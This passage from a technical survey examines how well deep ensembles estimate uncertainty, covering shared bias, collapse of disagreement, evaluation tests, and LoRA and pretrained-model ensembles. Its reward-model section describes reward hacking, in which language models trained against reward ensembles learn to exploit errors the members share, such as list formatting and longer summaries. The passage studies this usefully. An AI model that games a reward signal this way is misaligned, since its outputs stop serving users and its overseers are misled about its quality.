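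The ensemble was one of several reasons for this tenfold saving. The new method also updated both models continually as comparisons arrived, and a change to the training signal kept performance from collapsing. Asghari and colleagues credit large gains to both continual updating and exploration guided by uncertainty. As in the 2024 experiments, a larger reward model replaced the human raters and also scored the results, so the size of the saving with real people is unknown. Asghari and colleagues also project a thousandfold saving at a million comparisons, but they extrapolate from curves fitted to experiments with at most 200,000 training prompts.

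The measure of spread matters here because people's choices reveal only differences between rewards. Suppose one member gives two responses rewards of 1 and 0, and another gives them 6 and 5. Both predict that people will choose the better response 73% of the time, so they agree about every possible observation. Yet the standard deviation of each response's reward across the two members is 3.5. *RewardUQ* (2026) warns that such arbitrary offsets can make uncertainty estimates far too large, and keeps each member's weights close to their starting values, partly to prevent this. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) selects responses using upper and lower bounds, which are the mean reward plus or minus a multiple of the standard deviation. These bounds have the same problem unless training restricts the offsets. Infomax and double Thompson sampling avoid it, since adding a constant to all of a member's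 rewards changes neither its predicted choices nor its favourite response.

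## Errors that all members share

An ensemble's spread does not reveal an error that all members share, however many members there are. Members share an error when training pulls them all towards the same wrong function, or when the data do not determine the answer and they all learn the same compromise.

### Noise, bias and variance

Suppose the outcome at some input is y = f + ε, where f is the true mean and the noise ε has variance σ². Training on a random dataset with a random seed gives a prediction $\hat f$, and $\bar f$ is the average of such predictions over all datasets and seeds. The expected squared error on a new outcome is

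$$E\big[(y-\hat f)^2\big] = \underbrace{\sigma^2}_{\text{noise}} + \underbrace{(f-\bar f)^2}_{\text{squared bias}} + \underbrace{E\big[(\hat f-\bar f)^2\big]}_{\text{variance}}$$

The cross terms vanish because the new noise is independent of the training and $\hat f - \bar f$ has mean zero. Jiménez and colleagues use a version of this formula that also covers other losses. They count both bias and variance as epistemic, because both would be zero if $f$ were known.

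Comparing members can reveal at most the variance, because the bias depends on the true function f, which nobody knows. If every member predicts 3 where the true value is 5, the squared bias is 4 and the spread is zero, and training more members changes neither.

A model that is too simple to represent f is always biased. Flexible networks largely avoid that problem, but weight decay, early stopping and other forms of regularisation add bias even when the network could represent f exactly. They also reduce the variance, so a more biased ensemble can look more certain. In the earlier example with four observations and a noise variance of 1, a penalty of strength λ multiplies the sample mean by 4/(4 + λ). If the true θ is 2, the errors are:

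| Penalty λ | Variance | Squared bias | Expected squared error of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| 4 | 0.06 | 1.00 | 1.06 |

An ensemble that adds the right noise to its targets matches the variance column exactly. Its spread falls by three quarters from the first row to the last, while the error quadruples.

Random prior draws partly correct this. With λ = 1 and a N(0, 1) prior, they raise the ensemble's variance from 0.16 to the posterior's 0.20. The added 0.04 equals the squared bias, θ²/25, averaged over true values θ drawn from the prior. The posterior variance therefore accounts for the bias from shrinkage only on average, and only if the prior is right. When θ is 2, the squared bias is 0.16, four times the added variance.

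### Errors recorded as noise

Jiménez and colleagues demonstrate the problem on the synthetic regression task they used to compare ensembles with new datasets. The true function is sin(1/(5(x + 0.16)³)) and the noise variance is x⁴. Below x = 0.2, the function completes about seven full oscillations with practically no noise. Above 0.4, it is smooth but the outcomes are noisy. Most inputs lie at the noisy end, so only about seven of 100 training examples fall below 0.2.

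A deep ensemble failed to fit the oscillations, a failure that Jiménez and colleagues attribute to regularisation. Its members made similar errors, so the estimated epistemic uncertainty was low where the predictions were worst. The ensemble also estimated high noise there, although the outcomes contained almost no noise.

The training loss explains why. Each member outputs a mean m and a noise variance v, and minimises the average of

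$$\frac{(y-m)^2}{2v} + \frac{\log v}{2}$$

For a given m, the best v is the average squared distance between the outcomes and m, which is σ² + (f − m)². The squared error of the prediction therefore counts as noise. If a member predicts zero throughout a noiseless sine wave, for example, its best noise variance is one half, the mean square of a sine. (A network that has memorised its training outcomes has the opposite problem and estimates too little noise.)

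With 100 examples, the deep ensemble's average bias was 0.147 and the average variance between its members was 0.007. Jiménez and colleagues compare these numbers directly, but the bias is in the units of the outcome and the variance is in squared units. The squared bias is 0.022, about three times the variance. With 500 examples, the squared bias is 0.010 and the variance is 0.004. Some of the measured bias is probably data variability, because similar networks averaged over 20 datasets had a bias of only 0.084 with 100 examples. Even with 500 examples, the ensemble overestimated the noise in the oscillating region.

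The effect can be small on average. Jiménez and colleagues trained five networks on all 1.2 million of the New York taxi rides and used their noise estimates in place of the true noise. A deep ensemble trained on 1% of the rides estimated an average noise variance of 0.1222, which is 0.0004 above this reference. The gap was wider for rides with less accurate predictions. The reference would also contain any bias that persists with more data, so this comparison would not reveal it.

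Held-out outcomes may not reveal the mistake, because the excess noise estimate makes up for the missing epistemic uncertainty. The total predicted variance can therefore be about right, and the prediction intervals can have roughly the right coverage. But a user who believed the split between noise and epistemic uncertainty would conclude that more data in the oscillating region was useless, when that is where it would help most. Repeated measurements at one input would reveal the mistake. If ten measurements at x = 0.1 agree to within a few hundredths while the ensemble's noise estimate has a standard deviation of 0.7, most of that estimated noise must be prediction error.

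### A question the data cannot answer

In the oscillating region, enough further examples would let a flexible network learn the function. Young constructs a problem in which further examples of the same kind never help:

- The input x is either 0 or 1, and every training example has x = 0.
- Nature draws a hidden bit J once, with equal chances of 0 and 1.
- At x = 0, each label is a fair coin toss, whatever J is.
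- At x = 1, the label equals J.

The task is to predict the label at x = 1. Examples at x = 0 are equally probable under both values of J, so by Bayes' rule each value keeps probability one half no matter how many of them are observed. Someone who knew J would be certain of the label, so mutual information, which disagreement among members estimates, counts the entire bit of uncertainty as epistemic. A single observation at x = 1 reveals J and removes this uncertainty.

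A model trained only on adult patients could wrongly predict how a child will respond to a drug. Records from more adults may contain no information about how children's responses differ.

In a noisy version, the label at x = 1 equals J with probability 0.9. The total uncertainty is then 0.693 nats, of which 0.325 is aleatoric and 0.368 is epistemic. A million examples at x = 0 leave the epistemic part unchanged. One observation at x = 1 lowers it to 0.146 on average, and a second lowers it further, to 0.083.

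Hüllermeier and Waegeman define epistemic uncertainty as the reducible part of the total. If "reducible" means that more training data would remove it, the 0.368 nats are not epistemic by this definition but are epistemic by the usual measure. Young concludes that no classification can satisfy both the definition and the measure, and proposes three categories instead of two: aleatoric uncertainty, epistemic uncertainty that more of the same data would remove, and epistemic uncertainty that only a different source of data would remove. The last two require different actions, and a single epistemic score does not show which is needed.

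The contradiction is exact only if the training data never include x = 1. If one example in a thousand has x = 1, and labels there are noiseless, the expected epistemic uncertainty at x = 1 after n examples is 0.999ⁿ bits, which is 0.90 after 100 examples and 0.007 after 5,000. A rare kind of input therefore behaves like a missing one until the dataset is large.

An observation can increase epistemic uncertainty. Let J and the outcome Y be independent fair bits, and let a sensor show whether they are equal. Before the reading, knowing J would not help to predict Y, so all the uncertainty about Y is aleatoric. After the reading, J determines Y, so all the uncertainty is epistemic. The probability that Y is 1 remains one half, so the reading changes only how the uncertainty is classified.

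### Members that learn the same compromise

Exact posterior samples would represent the noisy two-region problem correctly. Half would predict 0.9 at x = 1 and half 0.1, and their disagreement would be 0.368 nats (0.531 bits, as in the first section's table). Young's collapse theorem gives conditions under which trained networks instead all end up making the same predictions, so their disagreement tends to zero. The conditions are that the training objective has a single best predictor, that the network can represent it, and that training reaches it from any seed. The epistemic uncertainty does not change, because it is a property of the problem.

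Young tested this by training networks across many tasks, each with its own hidden bit J. Every batch contained 256 new tasks. The input was 12 labels from x = 0, and the target was a label from x = 1. The 12 labels carry no information about J, so the prediction with the lowest expected log-loss is the average over tasks, 0.5. In ensembles of eight small networks, disagreement fell from 0.231 nats after ten training steps to 0.00035 after 30,000, about a thousandth of the true value of 0.368. The early disagreement came from the random starting weights, so it was no better as a measurement.

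The trained networks gave the correct probability for the label, 0.5, given the data available to the networks. The mistake was to treat their disagreement as a measure of epistemic uncertainty. The same problem applies to models such as TabPFN, which learn from many datasets to give an averaged answer for a new one. Training more copies of such a model from new seeds cannot restore the spread that averaging removed. The martingale posterior methods described earlier avoid this problem because their spread does not come from seeds.

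An ensemble fitted to a single dataset is in a different position. It never sees a label at x = 1, so the loss does not determine the prediction there and there is no single best predictor. Logistic regression with log-odds b + wx shows what happens. The examples at x = 0 determine b, which is close to zero because about half their labels are 1. As in the earlier linear model, training never changes the weight that the data do not inform, here w. If its starting values have standard deviation α, the disagreement at x = 1 is:

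| Starting scale α | Disagreement (nats) |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.09 |
| 3.5 | 0.37 |

The disagreement does not collapse, but it matches the true value of 0.368 only if α happens to be about 3.5. So the experiment with many tasks is not direct evidence about ordinary deep ensembles, although their disagreement is no more reliable in this problem.

As in the linear model, weight decay removes this spread, and after long training all members predict about 0.5. Resampling doesn't prevent this, because it varies only b. With n examples, resampling adds roughly 1/(2n) nats of disagreement at x = 1, which is 0.005 for 100 examples and 0.00005 for 10,000. The ensemble would appear to grow more certain about x = 1 from data that contain nothing about it. Random prior functions would keep the members apart, but by an amount the user chooses.

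### Disputes about the definition

Many researchers would reply that "reducible" means reducible in principle, by some kind of data. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) takes a broad view, in which better modelling and better theory, as well as more data, can reduce epistemic uncertainty, and aleatoric uncertainty is irreducible only within a chosen modelling framework. According to *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (Alamri, Caprio and Brown, 2026), Sale and colleagues also defend the distinction between the two kinds and blame its apparent failures on particular mathematical frameworks.

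Young agrees that the broad reading removes the contradiction, but argues that researchers rely on the narrow one in practice. They validate uncertainty estimates by showing that the estimates shrink as the dataset grows, and they build systems that collect more examples from the same source when epistemic uncertainty is high.

The defenders are right that a posterior is always relative to a model. Suppose a second statistician assumes that labels at x = 1 are fair coin tosses, just like those at x = 0. This statistician also predicts 0.5 at x = 1 but classifies the whole bit of uncertainty as aleatoric. No number of examples at x = 0 can show which of the two models is right. It is unreasonable to expect an ensemble to detect J when neither its data nor its design contains any information about J.

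Researchers who agree on a model can still disagree about how much epistemic uncertainty there is. In *Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents*, Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) consider someone who has narrowed the possibilities to two models, one that predicts "yes" with certainty and one that predicts "no" with certainty. Young's noiseless problem is an example. The epistemic uncertainty is as large as it can be when measured by disagreement between the models, but it is close to zero under some axiomatic definitions because only two models remain. Their blog post from the same year, *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy*, recommends describing uncertainty by its sources and by the task at hand.

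*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* traces much of the confusion to researchers using "epistemic uncertainty" for at least three quantities: the entropy of the parameters, the mutual information that disagreement among members estimates, and the amount by which unlimited data would lower the entropy of the prediction. These can differ greatly. For a coin with a uniform prior on its bias, the mutual information before the first toss is 0.28 bits, which is the reduction in entropy from unlimited tosses, averaged over the prior. The actual reduction is zero for a fair coin and one bit for a coin with two heads.

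The paper's alternative defines uncertainty as the expected loss of the best action under current beliefs, which is the variance for squared error and the entropy for log-loss. The reducible part is the amount this loss is expected to fall once new data arrive, so it depends on the loss function, the learning method and the plan for collecting data. In the two-region problem, sampling at x = 1 removes the uncertainty, while sampling at x = 0 does not reduce it. The definition avoids the contradiction because users must state their plan. In practice, they have to simulate the new data from their own model, which may be wrong.

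Alamri and colleagues derive many of the competing measures from one formula with three terms. Two of the terms, the members' disagreement and their average entropy, depend only on the predictions. The third, which they call grounding, is the discrepancy between the averaged prediction and the true distribution. An error that all members share appears in this third term, which nobody can compute without information about the true distribution.

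### What the usual tests measure

A user who only needs to rank inputs by uncertainty may not need the correct scale. The earlier linear ensemble, for instance, had the wrong starting scale but still ranked the inputs correctly. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* reports a similar result in active learning, where a program chooses which examples people should label next. Choosing by mutual information worked better than choosing by the entropy of the prediction, even though the entropy tended to be the better estimate of how much uncertainty unlimited data would remove. This is possibly because mutual information tracks how much the next label would reveal about the parameters, which matters more for choosing the next example.

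Shared bias can distort the ranking of uncertainty estimates as well as their scale. In a synthetic regression problem, Jiménez and colleagues found that bias was largely uncorrelated with the epistemic estimates across the methods they tested.

Researchers often evaluate epistemic uncertainty by how well it supports active learning or out-of-distribution detection, which means recognising inputs from a different source than the training data. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, argue that neither tests what the common measures estimate. For an exact posterior under a correct model, mutual information equals the expected regret, meaning the excess error of the prediction over the best possible one. The ideal score for an input differs between tasks:

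| Task | Ideal score |
|---|---|
| Identifying regret | Excess error at this input |
| Selective prediction (abstaining on some inputs) | Total expected error at this input, including noise |
| Out-of-distribution detection | How much more common the input is in the other source than in the training source |
| Active learning, one label | How much labelling this input would improve the retrained model across all inputs |

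The score for out-of-distribution detection does not involve the labels. In the two-region problem, a perfect detector would flag x = 1 even if the label there were already known.

To measure regret, Paplhám and colleagues used datasets in which several people labelled each image, and treated the distribution of their answers as the truth. CIFAR-10H provides about 50 labels for each CIFAR-10 test image, DCIC is a group of datasets from fields such as microscopy, and APPA-REAL contains guesses of people's ages from photographs. They ranked 14 uncertainty methods on each task and computed the correlations between the rankings. Where two numbers appear, the first is for unfamiliar images that resemble the training data and the second is for images that differ more from it.

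| Data | Regret, two seeds | Regret and out-of-distribution detection | Regret and active learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H | 0.93 | 0.18, 0.04 | 0.18 |
| DCIC (median) | 0.71 | 0.21 | −0.06 |
| APPA-REAL | 0.92 | 0.64, 0.47 | −0.08 |

With only 14 methods, chance typically produces correlations of up to about 0.28 in either direction, so most of the correlations between tasks are indistinguishable from zero. The evidence against active learning as a test is more consistent than that against out-of-distribution detection. Detection agreed moderately with regret on APPA-REAL, and on CIFAR-10H the agreement rose to between 0.22 and 0.53 under two other losses.

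Paplhám and colleagues also chose training examples by the true regret rather than an estimate of it. On DCIC, for networks trained on one label per image, the median accuracy over the course of active learning was 4% lower than with random choices. On APPA-REAL, the true regret worked better than random choices, but standard scores such as the entropy of the prediction generally worked better still. Choosing examples by regret can therefore work badly even when regret is measured perfectly, because an input with a large error may be so unusual that its label improves few other predictions.

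On CIFAR-10H, the methods ranked similarly on selective prediction and regret, with a correlation of 0.96, because total error and regret put the images in nearly the same order. The correlation was only 0.25 on one DCIC dataset where label noise made up most of the error.

Regret includes bias as well as variance, so the regret test can catch an error that every member makes. However, the test requires several labels for each test input, and most datasets have only one. If the people who label the data share a mistake, the reference will contain it. Each dataset's results also come from one network architecture and a few seeds.

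## Ensembles of large and pretrained models

Most of the networks in the experiments so far were small, and most ensemble members were trained from scratch. Large networks tend to make more similar predictions than small ones, even when they are trained separately. Because pretraining a large network takes a lot of compute, users usually fine-tune all the members from one pretrained model, which makes their predictions even more similar. The spread of the predictions can therefore shrink even if the data leave just as much undetermined.

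### Averages inside a network

An average of k independent predictions, each with variance σ², has variance σ²/k, so two such averages differ less than two single predictions. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (Kirsch, 2025) applies this to ensembles whose members are themselves ensembles. If each member averages two networks, one predicting 0.9 and the other 0.1, every member predicts 0.5. The members then do not disagree, although the disagreement among the underlying networks is 0.531 bits. As each average includes more networks, the disagreement between the averages tends to zero.

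Kirsch hypothesises that a wide network averages over many internal parts in the same way, and that this makes separately trained wide networks agree. He trained ten-member ensembles on handwritten digits and widened the hidden layers by a factor of up to 128. The last column gives the probability that a picture of clothing gets a higher uncertainty score than a digit.

| Width | Accuracy | Disagreement, digits | Disagreement, clothing | Detection of clothing |
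|---|---|---|---|---|
| ×1 | 98.0% | 0.040 | 0.228 | 0.824 |
| ×8 | 98.5% | 0.018 | 0.162 | 0.842 |
| ×32 | 98.7% | 0.011 | 0.110 | 0.847 |
| ×128 | 98.5% | 0.010 | 0.110 | 0.848 |

Disagreement fell by half or more, even on unfamiliar images, while detection improved slightly. Disagreement on digits would have fallen to about 0.0003 if the widest network averaged 128 times as many independent parts, but it stopped falling at around ×32. One possible reason is that the parts are correlated. Another is the random starting function, part of which survives training. This function varies just as much in a wider network, because standard initialisers in effect divide the sum of the hidden units' contributions by the square root of the width, not by the width. Infinitely wide networks all reach the same function only if the starting function is zero, although Kirsch writes that they do so whatever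 their initialisation.

Kirsch also extracted ten sub-networks from a single wide network by training masks that switch off some of its weights. Their disagreement on clothing was 0.086, compared with 0.114 for ten separately trained networks of the same width. But the masks' training objective rewarded disagreement, so this is weak evidence that the full network averages over such sub-networks. Kirsch does not regard the mechanism as proved.

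Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition*, trained ensembles of image classifiers with between 4 and 41 million parameters. Larger networks were more accurate and better at detecting unfamiliar images, but disagreement's share of the total entropy fell to about 20%. Some of this decline is arithmetic, because larger networks are also more confident, and a small ensemble of confident members has few ways to disagree slightly. Suppose there are two classes and the average prediction gives the second a probability of 2%. With 50 members, one could be certain of the second class and the rest certain of the first, so disagreement would account for all of the entropy. With five members, disagreement is greatest when four are certain of the first class and the fifth gives the second a probability of 10%, and it then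 accounts for only 34% of the entropy. Adding members also raised the share in the experiments.

### Ensemble variance as a measure of capacity

*Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* (Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss, 2025) shows that, under mild conditions, the average of infinitely many random-feature models exactly equals the prediction of a single model with infinitely many features. A random-feature model computes D random functions of the input and fits only the coefficients that combine them. The result applies when D exceeds the number of examples n, so that each model fits every example exactly. The coefficients start at zero, and the members of the ensemble differ only in their random features.

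The variance between members is therefore the expected squared difference between one member and the infinitely wide model. In other words, it measures how much the prediction would change if the model had more capacity. For Gaussian features, the variance at an input x is

$$\frac{v(x)\,\|h_\infty\|^2}{D-n-1}$$

where v(x) is the noiseless Gaussian-process posterior variance and $\|h_\infty\|^2$ measures the complexity of the infinitely wide model's function. Such an ensemble ranks inputs correctly, but its scale depends on D. With 100 examples, going from 201 features to 1,101 divides the variance by ten, although the data and the posterior stay the same.

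With more realistic features, even the ranking can be wrong. In a test with six examples and 200 ReLU features, the ensemble variance and the posterior variance differed substantially in shape. Dern and colleagues conclude that the variance of an overparameterised ensemble does not generally correspond to any conventional notion of uncertainty, and advise caution in safety-critical uses.

This is compatible with the earlier result that training only the last layer of an infinitely wide network gives exact posterior samples, because the two results assume different starting coefficients. In the earlier result, the coefficients start at random values, which supply all the spread. In this theorem they start at zero, so the spread comes only from having finitely many features and vanishes as D grows. An ordinary deep ensemble has both sources of spread, but the theorem covers only the spread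 from having finitely many features.

The theorem also bears on accuracy, because the average of M models with D features each has the same expected prediction as one model with MD features, and roughly the same variance. Ruben, Tong and colleagues (2024) prove in *No Free Lunch From Random Feature Ensembles* that the single large model always has the lowest error when the total number of features is fixed and the best penalty is used. Ensembles of overparameterised models come close to that error.

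### Agreement in graph networks

Ensemble members can also agree too much when the networks are of ordinary size. Graph neural networks make predictions about linked items, such as points on a road network, and each layer mixes an item's features with those of its neighbours. Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy (2026), in *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?*, compared five-member ensembles with single networks on eight datasets. In classification, ensembling raised the likelihood of the test labels by less than 1%, compared with about 20% in well-known vision experiments. In regression, the gain was typically about 5% and at most about 14%. Under distribution shift, where errors grow and members should disagree more, the gain stayed below 3%.

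Even these gains came mostly from more accurate average predictions. On two of three regression datasets, combining the ensemble's mean with the noise variance of a single member gave almost the same improvement. Averaging the members' weights generally produced a worse network, which shows that the weights differed, but the members computed nearly the same function.

Vieira and colleagues trace this to the mixing of neighbours, which makes predictions smooth across the graph. Define the roughness of a set of predictions as the sum of squared differences between neighbours. If all members fit the labelled items exactly, the sum of their variances over the other items is at most

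$$\frac{\rho - \mathcal{E}_{\min}}{\lambda}$$

Here ρ bounds the members' average roughness, $\mathcal{E}_{\min}$ is the least roughness that fits the labels, and λ is larger when the unlabelled items are better connected to labelled ones. For a single unlabelled item between two labelled ones, λ is 2, so if the members' average roughness is at most 0.02 above the minimum, the variance of their predictions for this item is at most 0.01.

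The members agreed more closely than the remaining uncertainty warranted. In predicting unmeasured traffic speeds on a road network, the ensemble had a negative log-likelihood of 2.39, worse than the 1.37 from predicting the same distribution everywhere. A Gaussian process on the network scored 0.98, and its uncertainty grew with distance from the measured points.

### Where ensembles gain with size

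Results for language models are more favourable to ensembles. In *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) define spread as the average loss of the members minus the loss of their combined prediction. Across several model families, spread falls roughly as $N^{-\gamma}$, where N is the number of parameters and γ is between 0.08 and 0.20. The reducible loss that remains after combining the members falls faster.

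For the Qwen models, the two exponents are 0.118 and 0.276, so a tenfold increase in size reduces the spread by 24% and the rest of the reducible loss by 47%. If the spread made up 20% of a member's reducible loss before the increase, it would make up 26% afterwards. This rise is compatible with the falling share that Christensen and colleagues found, because they divide disagreement by total entropy, which includes aleatoric uncertainty. The main weakness of the new estimate is that nobody knows the irreducible loss of text, and for some plausible values the share hardly rises.

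Among larger models, spread was also better than a single model's entropy at identifying passages where a model had more to learn. However, the comparison used another language model as its reference, so it would miss any error that the reference shared with the ensemble members.

Despite the growing share, most ensembles had a higher loss on ordinary text than a single larger model using the same total computation, although the gap generally narrowed with size. On specialised data such as chess games, music and chemical formulas, the spread was up to several times larger, and some ensembles beat the larger model. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also cite 2026 work by Kim and colleagues, in which ensembles outperformed larger language models when training reused the same data many times with well-tuned regularisation.

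In *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?*, Razafindralambo, Sun and colleagues (2026) combined several diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. Ensembling generally lowered the training loss but did not consistently improve image quality.

### Members with the same pretraining

Ensemble members that start from one pretrained model can differ only through newly added layers, the order of the fine-tuning examples, or which examples they receive. In the linear model from the section on random initialisation, such members all keep the same values for the weights that the data do not inform.

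In the example with one training input at (1, 0) and a query at (0.6, 0.8), suppose pretraining has set the second weight to 0.3 when the correct value is 1. Fine-tuning doesn't change this weight, so every member is wrong by 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 at the query, and the spread is zero. Resampling the fine-tuning data can add spread elsewhere, as it did for the news classifier that Jain and Bates fine-tuned, but it cannot reveal this error. The members agree here for a different reason than in Young's collapse theorem, which concerns objectives with a single best predictor.

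Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured the effect of shared training by splitting a run into branches. The branches started from the same partly trained network and continued with the remaining data in different orders. If they separated after a fraction s of training, the share of the spread they lost, relative to fully independent runs, was about $0.857\,s^{0.445}$. For five members, this gives:

| Shared fraction of training | Training cost, in full runs | Spread kept |
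|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 100% |
| 10% | 4.6 | 69% |
| 50% | 3 | 37% |
| 90% | 1.4 | 18% |

The early part of training therefore accounts for far more of the variety than its length would suggest. The experiments used small character-level models and branched no later than 62.5% of the way through training, so the last row is an extrapolation.

### Adapter ensembles

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) greatly reduces the memory needed for fine-tuned ensembles. It freezes each pretrained weight matrix W and trains a correction BA, the product of a tall, narrow matrix B and a short, wide matrix A. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a correction of rank 8 has 65,536 trainable numbers, about 0.4% of the original 16.8 million. Wang, Aitchison and Rudolph (2023), in *LoRA ensembles for large language model fine-tuning*, proposed giving each ensemble member its own corrections, called adapters,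 on one shared base model, since many users cannot hold even five large models in memory. They reported consistent improvements in accuracy and uncertainty estimates.

Calibration can improve without disagreement between ensemble members. *LoRA-Ensemble* (2024) found that a single model with adapters, without ensembling, was better calibrated in most experiments than an ensemble of 16 separate networks. Restricting the number of trainable weights may have prevented overconfidence, and calibration got worse when the adapters' rank was too high. More adapters could still improve accuracy.

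Adapter ensembles have much less spread than independently pretrained models. In the branching experiments, pairs of adapters trained from a checkpoint at 62.5% of the run had a quarter to a half of the spread of fully trained branches from the same checkpoint. Those branches had only about 30% of the spread of independently pretrained models, so the adapters had roughly 8–15%. Raising the adapters' rank to half the network's width still gave less than half the spread of the fully trained branches.

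Some methods nevertheless measure epistemic uncertainty by the disagreement between adapters. *Uncertainty quantification in fine-tuned LLMs using LoRA ensembles* (2024) trained five adapters on the seven-billion-parameter Mistral-7b and treated the pretrained model as the prior. Every member then has the same prior centre instead of its own random draw, which in the linear model removes the spread between members wherever the fine-tuning data provide no information. *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery* (2026) computes the disagreement between adapters at every token (a word or part of a word) and interprets the average entropy of the members as aleatoric uncertainty. But if the frozen base model does not encode a fact, all the adapters may give similarly spread-out predictions, and the formula then counts this shared lack of knowledge as randomness in the world.

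### Reward-model ensembles

Training another model to maximise a fine-tuned ensemble's predictions is a harder test of the ensemble, because the training can exploit its errors. A language model trained for high predicted rewards can learn to produce responses that the reward model overrates, a problem known as over-optimisation or reward hacking. An ensemble helps if its members overrate different responses. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) used members that differed only in their random seeds.

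Gleave and Irving obtained poor results with reward-model ensembles and suspected that the shared pretrained model was the cause. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Helping or Herding?* At each of three sizes, up to three billion parameters, they pretrained five copies of a language model from different seeds and fine-tuned each copy five times. The 25 reward models for each task and size had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary test data. But on two of the tasks, a pair of models with different pretraining picked different best responses from a set of 16 more than half the time.

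For a summarisation task, they used the largest reward models to pick the best of several sampled summaries. A still larger reward model then judged how often the chosen summary was better than one from the original language model:

| Reward model | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Single model | 85.3% |
| Five members, same pretraining | 87.3% |
| Five members, different pretraining | 90% |

Different pretraining more than doubled the benefit of the ensemble. The seeds also determined which part of the corpus each copy saw, so these members differed in their data as well. (In the experiments by Ravanbakhsh and colleagues, changing the data order as well as the starting weights increased the spread by only about 4%.)

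The members of even these ensembles shared some errors. When a language model was trained against them to be a helpful assistant, about 50% of its answers were formatted as lists, compared with about 8% in the human preference data. In another task, its summaries became twice as long. All the members rewarded these patterns, so neither their average reward nor their disagreement revealed the problem.

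Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give a formula for this. If J members have errors with variance σ² and average correlation ρ, then the error of their average and the expected variance between their scores are

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac1J+\frac{J-1}{J}\rho\right) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sigma^2\,\frac{J-1}{J}(1-\rho)$$

For five members with σ² = 1, this gives:

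| Correlation of errors | Error variance of the average | Variance between members |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.08 |

As the correlation between the members' errors rises, the members agree more but their average becomes less reliable. With a correlation of 0.9, even an unlimited number of members leaves an error variance of 0.9. Choosing the response with the highest average score makes the problem worse. If 100 responses are equally good and their errors are Gaussian and independent across responses, the highest average score overstates the quality of its response by about 1.1 when the members' errors are uncorrelated, and by about 2.4 when the correlation is 0.9. Afrin and Shihab prove that the shared error cannot be detected from the members' scores alone, so detecting it requires an outside measure of quality or further assumptions.

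More cautious ways of combining the scores have the same limit. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that several common rules are special cases or approximations of

$$\tilde r = -\beta\,\log E\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big]$$

where the expectation is over the members' rewards r and β is the strength of the penalty that keeps the language model close to its starting point. A very large β gives the average reward and a very small one the lowest. With β = 1, rewards of 2 and 4 combine to 2.57. But if both members give a reward of 4 to a response that deserves 1, the formula returns 4 for every β.

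Developers still use ensembles of this kind. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) takes both its reward and its uncertainty signal from three 1.7-billion-parameter models trained on bootstrap resamples of the preference data. The resampling makes the models differ in what they learn from those data, but not in what they learned before.

### The cost of each option

The cheapest option is the one in *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024), which gives each member only its own linear output layer on a shared network. For five members, the costs are:

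| What the members have separately | Training | Storage |
|---|---|---|
| All training | 5 pretraining runs | 5 full models |
| Second half of pretraining | Equivalent of 3 runs | 5 full models |
| Fine-tuning of all weights | 1 run and 5 fine-tunings | 5 full models |
| Adapters | 1 run and 5 adapter trainings | 1 full model, 5 adapters |
| Output layers | 1 run and 1 joint fine-tuning | 1 full model, 5 small layers |

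If a pretrained model already exists, the last three options need no further pretraining. The first four still compute a separate prediction for each member, so using the ensemble takes about five times as much computation as using one model. With separate output layers, the shared network runs only once.

Each additional independent member of a frontier-scale ensemble would require repeating the entire pretraining run and all the later training stages. By a common rule of thumb, pretraining takes six operations per parameter per token. Pretraining a hypothetical model with a trillion parameters, all used for every token, on 20 trillion tokens would therefore take 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each sustaining 400 trillion operations per second, would need 35 days. Pretraining five members on the same cluster would take nearly six months. With the same computation, the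 developer could instead train one model with 2.2 times as many parameters on 2.2 times as much data.
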